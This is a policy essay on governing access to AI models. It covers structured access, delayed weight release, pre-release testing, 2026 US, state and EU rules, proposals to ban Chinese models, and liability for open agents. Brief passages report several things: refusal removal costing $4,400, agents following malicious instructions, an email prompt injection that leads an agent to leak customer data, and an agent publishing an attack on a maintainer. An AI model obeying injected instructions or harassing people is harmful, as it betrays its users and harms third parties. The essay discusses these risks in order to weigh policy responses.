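Structured access means letting people use a model under conditions the developer can monitor and change. The usual form is an API. A filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer. The provider keeps a log and can close the account of someone who repeatedly rewords a refused question about a virus. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples. The provider checks the examples for anything dangerous and trains a private copy of the model on its own servers.

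A shopkeeper gets nearly all the practical benefit of an agent this way, and the provider can still act against abusers. But the shopkeeper has no protection from the provider unless a contract supplies some. The provider could, for example, promise a year's notice before closing a model, or deposit the weights with a trustee who would pass them to other hosts if the service ended. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order to stop came from the government.

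A provider that checks identities can offer different people different abilities. Anyone might get help fixing their own code, while only a verified security team could get a working attack. The modular models that Roland and colleagues trained would suit this approach, with the virology module reserved for approved laboratories.

Identity checks work better for a few dangerous abilities than for a whole model. Suppose a million people apply for access and ten of them want to do serious harm. If the check stops 90% of dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, it stops nine dangerous people and excludes about 50,000 honest ones. If only 2,000 biologists apply for a virology module, the same error rate excludes about 100. People without formal documents or a well-known employer are harder to verify, so they will be excluded more often. Tiered access also gives the provider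 more control over who benefits, which advocates of wide access object to.

### Delays and thresholds

A developer can offer a closed service first and publish the weights later. OpenAI also delayed publishing weights in 2019, releasing the smallest version of GPT-2 in February and the largest in November while it looked for signs of misuse. Moonshot waited only eleven days with Kimi K3, launching it on 16 July and publishing the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. That is too short to learn much about how people abuse a model.

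Longer delays leave honest users further behind the newest closed models. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continues, a frontier model whose weights are released after six months will complete tasks slightly less than half as long as the newest closed model can by then. After a year's delay, it will complete tasks about a fifth as long.

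Once the delay ends, users can modify the model and keep it for good, and the developer has no more control than if it had published on the first day. A rival can also end the delay's benefit early by releasing a similar model. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cites an American developer's finding in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. A developer that had planned in April to withhold a similar model's weights for a year would have delayed attackers by only five months.

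Another approach is to let developers publish the weights of any model below a set level of danger. Researchers and hosting companies keep all the benefits of open weights for most models, and users go without only the strongest ones. The main difficulty is measuring how dangerous a model is. Regulators can calculate the computing used in training fairly easily, but that is an indirect measure of danger. Tests are more direct, but they have to account for changes users will make. A user with a better agent framework than the testers had, for example, may get dangerous work from a model that passed.

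Users can also remove most of a model's refusals cheaply. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report gives $4,400 as the cost of cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from roughly 95% to 3–6%.

### Testing before release

Testing can show which of these arrangements suits a model. An agency or auditor checks the model for dangerous abilities and reports on them before the public gets access. Just Security proposes requiring every capable model, open or closed and wherever it comes from, to pass such tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, and would continue after release.

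Proposals differ on who should do the testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. By May, CAISI's parent department had voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

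Testing supports the premise that society can manage the harm, but it doesn't widen access by itself. It can narrow access, because tests can be expensive and whoever runs them gains power over who may publish. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, more than two-thirds of the computing bill for Olmo 3's final training run and about a hundred times the bill for NousCoder's. Small developers would need an exemption, a cheaper test or public money.

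### Subsidies and public computing

A government or charity could instead pay for people's use of existing services. One 50-step task a day costs about $31 a month with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1.50 with GPT-6 Luna. For a million people, the cost would be about $370 million a year with Kimi and $18 million with Luna. This would let people who can't afford agents use them, but it would strengthen whichever provider received the money. Vouchers that people could spend with any provider, including hosts of open models, would preserve competition. Recipients would still lose access if the funding ended.

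With public computing, a government or university owns the chips and lets people use them cheaply. If the machines run open-weight models, users can modify the models and no developer can withdraw them. California's AI safety law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Public computing could also fund the training of fully open models, which now depend on a few sponsors. The main weakness is that government officials who control the machines could read people's prompts or shut out critics, so several independent operators would be safer than one.

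| Option | Cost to users | Freedom to modify | Protection against withdrawal | Ability to stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release of weights | Own hardware or a host's price | Full, within the licence | Strong for existing versions | Very limited |
| Structured access | Provider's price | Whatever the provider allows | Weak | Strong |
| Identity-checked tiers | Provider's price and proof of identity | More for approved users | Weak | Strong, especially for the riskiest abilities |
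| Delayed release | Provider's price, then a host's | Full after the delay | Strong after the delay | Strong at first, then very limited |
| Open release below a threshold | Low for weaker models | Full for weaker models | Strong for weaker models | Depends on where the limit is |
| Testing before release | May rise to cover the tests | Depends on the release that follows | Depends on the release that follows | Can block a dangerous release |
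| Subsidised prices | Low or none | Same as the service | Weak, and funding may end | Same as the service |
| Public computing | Low or none | Full with open weights | Strong against companies, weak against governments | Only on public machines |

The most promising combination is to release models openly if they fall well below a tested limit, and to offer stronger ones through a cheap closed service with identity checks for a few dangerous abilities. Developers could publish the stronger models' weights once defences are ready. This would serve most shopkeepers and researchers well, but not users who need the most capable model and have reason to fear being cut off, such as dissidents or foreign companies that compete with the provider. None of these options fully protects those users without also giving attackers a permanent copy of the model.

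### The American testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The section on these models states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for developing or publishing models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

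The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but officials did so in a framework for carrying it out, which they showed companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it did not clearly define those abilities or risks. It would not restrict open models after their release, according to the same report. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy.

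This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. It would exempt open models from review even though their developers, unlike closed providers, couldn't withdraw them after release. BSS's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the likely aim was to help the United States compete with China. It also quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as saying that the United States still has no predictable process set by law.

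The exemption may have been brief. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials said at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include these models once they reached the frontier.

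The public can't check whether that happened. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records the non-profit Protect Democracy Project had requested, including a seven-page version of the framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. As of the start of December 2026, the order stands and taking part is voluntary, but the government has not publicly confirmed whether the framework covers open models.

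The secrecy is a particular problem for small developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have seen the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the framework now covers open models, some of the people it affects may not know what it requires.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

The American framework depends on cooperation, so it was unlikely to reach Chinese laboratories. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials suggested other measures, which Just Security lists as trade controls on what American companies may use, an emergency declaration to restrict transactions, a ban in government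 systems, disclosure rules and warning letters.

Most of the industry objected, as the July letter on open weights showed. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) confirmed that no blanket ban was in place as of 28 July. According to Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026), the White House was still considering a ban a month later, and a separate order to create a public-private body to supervise releases had reportedly stalled.

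On 20 November the Republican chairs of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. The results describe widespread, hard-to-trace use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one of Moonshot's models, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

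The chairs make 12 recommendations. Bot Mutiny reports that these would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, adds that the chairs want an American open-weight programme and a standard for tracing where models come from. These proposals are narrower than a general ban and are not binding. When the report came out, private companies could still use Chinese models, and a general ban was only an idea.

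The chairs compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The investigation's evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash, the food delivery company, made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Downloaded copies would keep working if relations with China worsened, though the chairs say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

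Their concern about hidden behaviour is better supported. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. TechRepublic describes government tests in which agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on American models to follow malicious instructions. Someone whose agent reads strangers' emails therefore has a practical reason to avoid the tested model, but not every Chinese model. An American model with the same weakness would be just as dangerous. The think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones.

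A ban would also leave companies with fewer cheap options. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the choice between costly American models and cheap Chinese ones as part of the problem. In the ranking the chairs used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged the president to back low-cost American models. A bill to promote such models was moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). But Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) found that the White House's August technology strategy names 15 critical fields without mentioning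 open weights.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 37 times the computing planned for Marin and roughly 100 times the amount used for Olmo 3's longest training stage. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The heaviest duties, publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

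California's law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. But California doesn't require a model to pass a state test, and a developer can release weights if its own plan allows it. The duty to report incidents works less well for open models, because a developer can't report misuse it never hears about. The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses a version of marginal risk, since it excludes risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from sources other than AI models.

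New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has no exemption for open weights. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws therefore exempt volunteers and universities because of their size, not because their models are open. Federal law could override both. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that members of both parties had circulated a draft that would temporarily block some state AI laws.

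### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on open developers. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, with information on the model's structure and use, under a free and open-source licence. Some open-weight models don't get this exemption because, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires very large users to seek separate permission.

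The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

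Olmo 3 and Marin fall well below the limit. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula for training compute, nearly four times the limit. Nous Research built its largest Hermes 4 model on Llama. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the original provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and Nous probably used less than 1%. This rule protects small laboratories, though a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

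A fixed computing limit also becomes looser as training improves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 is as capable as one that needed nine times as many in 2024, when the Act became law. Over time, the Act may therefore miss models more capable than any that existed when legislators chose the limit, unless the Commission designates them.

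Agent frameworks get a broader exemption. The Act mostly exempts free and open-source AI systems unless someone offers them for a use that is banned, high-risk (such as screening job applicants) or subject to disclosure rules. Publishing OpenClaw's code therefore brings few duties, but a company that sells a recruitment agent built on it would have many.

### Copies beyond a government's reach

A national rule binds developers, hosts and businesses within the country, but it can't remove copies held abroad. Someone with a one-gigabit connection can download Kimi K3's weights in about three and a half hours. If the United States banned the model, American hosts would stop offering it and Airbnb's lawyers would check the company's servers for copies. The people most likely to obey the ban are unlikely to cause harm anyway, while a criminal could ignore it and download the model from another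 country.

The same problem affects rules for a country's own developers. If the United States required tests and China didn't, an American company might withhold a dangerous model, and a Chinese company might release a similar one months later. The rule would still delay such a model's release and stop American developers from being first. The EU tries to cover foreign developers too by applying its AI Act to any provider that offers a model in Europe. The Commission can restrict sales there and fine the provider, but it would struggle to collect the fine from a foreign company with no European business.

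Advocates of regulation have three main replies.

Just Security suggests a neutral international testing agency whose results every government would accept, and proposes inviting China to help design it. China already requires developers to submit public AI services for approval, though mainly to control political content. Very few countries have developers near the frontier, so an agreement would at first need nearly all of those countries, but not every government. A single public release by a country that broke the agreement would defeat its purpose. If five countries each had an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement in a given year, the chance that all five kept it would be 59%.

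A government that can't control copies of a model may still be able to control the hardware needed to train the next one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The House Select Committee on China argues that China still can't make enough frontier chips, but that the United States has wasted this advantage through gaps in its policy and enforcement. But according to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that openness lets China work "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

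Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and the lag between open and closed models fits the commission's view. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips should be about two years behind. The measured lag is closer to four months, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, perhaps through more efficient training, distillation and rented or smuggled chips. Chip controls may still slow them down, and may matter more as training runs grow. But the controls don't affect weights that are already public, and they make AI more expensive for ordinary people in the countries they target. They may also encourage open release, if Krywko is right that companies short of chips publish weights so that their models can run on other people's chips.

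*Rules on use.* Governments can punish harmful acts without restricting the model. Section 4 of the June order takes this approach by directing prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI, including agents, to break into computers. Governments can adopt such rules without agreeing on which models are dangerous, and the rules don't burden honest users. They work best when police can identify and reach the offenders.

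Attackers are often hard to identify in cybersecurity. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking agent running on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Bot Mutiny reports that when another open-source agent framework was used to attack East Asian universities, Amazon could link the attackers to China with only "moderate confidence". For an engineered disease, punishment would come far too late. Rules on use therefore work well against fraud and most ordinary misuse, but poorly against rare disasters.

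### Who is responsible for an open agent

Rules on use also require someone to hold responsible, and an open agent may have many makers. Suppose the shopkeeper runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model that a volunteer fine-tuned and a hosting company runs, and with a skill that a stranger wrote. A malicious email gets the agent to send the shop's customer list to a fraudster, who steals from the customers.

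The fraudster is most to blame but may never be found. The customers would probably claim against the shop next. The shopkeeper gave the agent access to the list and let it send mail without approval. Under European data protection law, the shop must compensate people for unlawful handling of their data unless it can prove it was in no way responsible. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that another party caused the harm.

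The shopkeeper might then blame the framework's risky defaults. The MIT licence supplies the code "as is" and rejects liability for damage, which makes a claim by the shopkeeper difficult. The customers never accepted that licence, so it doesn't decide their claims, but they would have to show that the developers owed them a duty of care and breached it. Courts have rarely applied that test to volunteers who give away code.

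New European rules on defective products go further for some kinds of damage. They treat software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and they apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product it sells is liable for defects in the free parts too. The rules cover injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not money lost to a fraudster, so the shop's customers would have to rely on other laws.

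Putting responsibility on the commercial seller makes sense because a seller can set safer defaults, check skills and buy insurance. Making every volunteer liable would probably end projects like OpenClaw. But exempting them leaves a gap when a private person assembles an agent from free parts. No company sold the result, and its owner may have neither the skill to judge the risk nor the money to pay for the damage. Model developers fall between volunteer and seller. Moonshot gives away weights partly to advertise its paid service, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity.

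Victims also have to find the owner. The agent that published a blog post attacking a matplotlib maintainer used an account whose owner wasn't obvious. Websites could require agents to use accounts linked to a person who can be contacted, though this would end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it. Even when the owner is known, it can be hard to show whether the model, the skill or the settings caused the harm. The best evidence is usually the framework's record of prompts and tool calls, which the owner can delete because it is stored on their computer.
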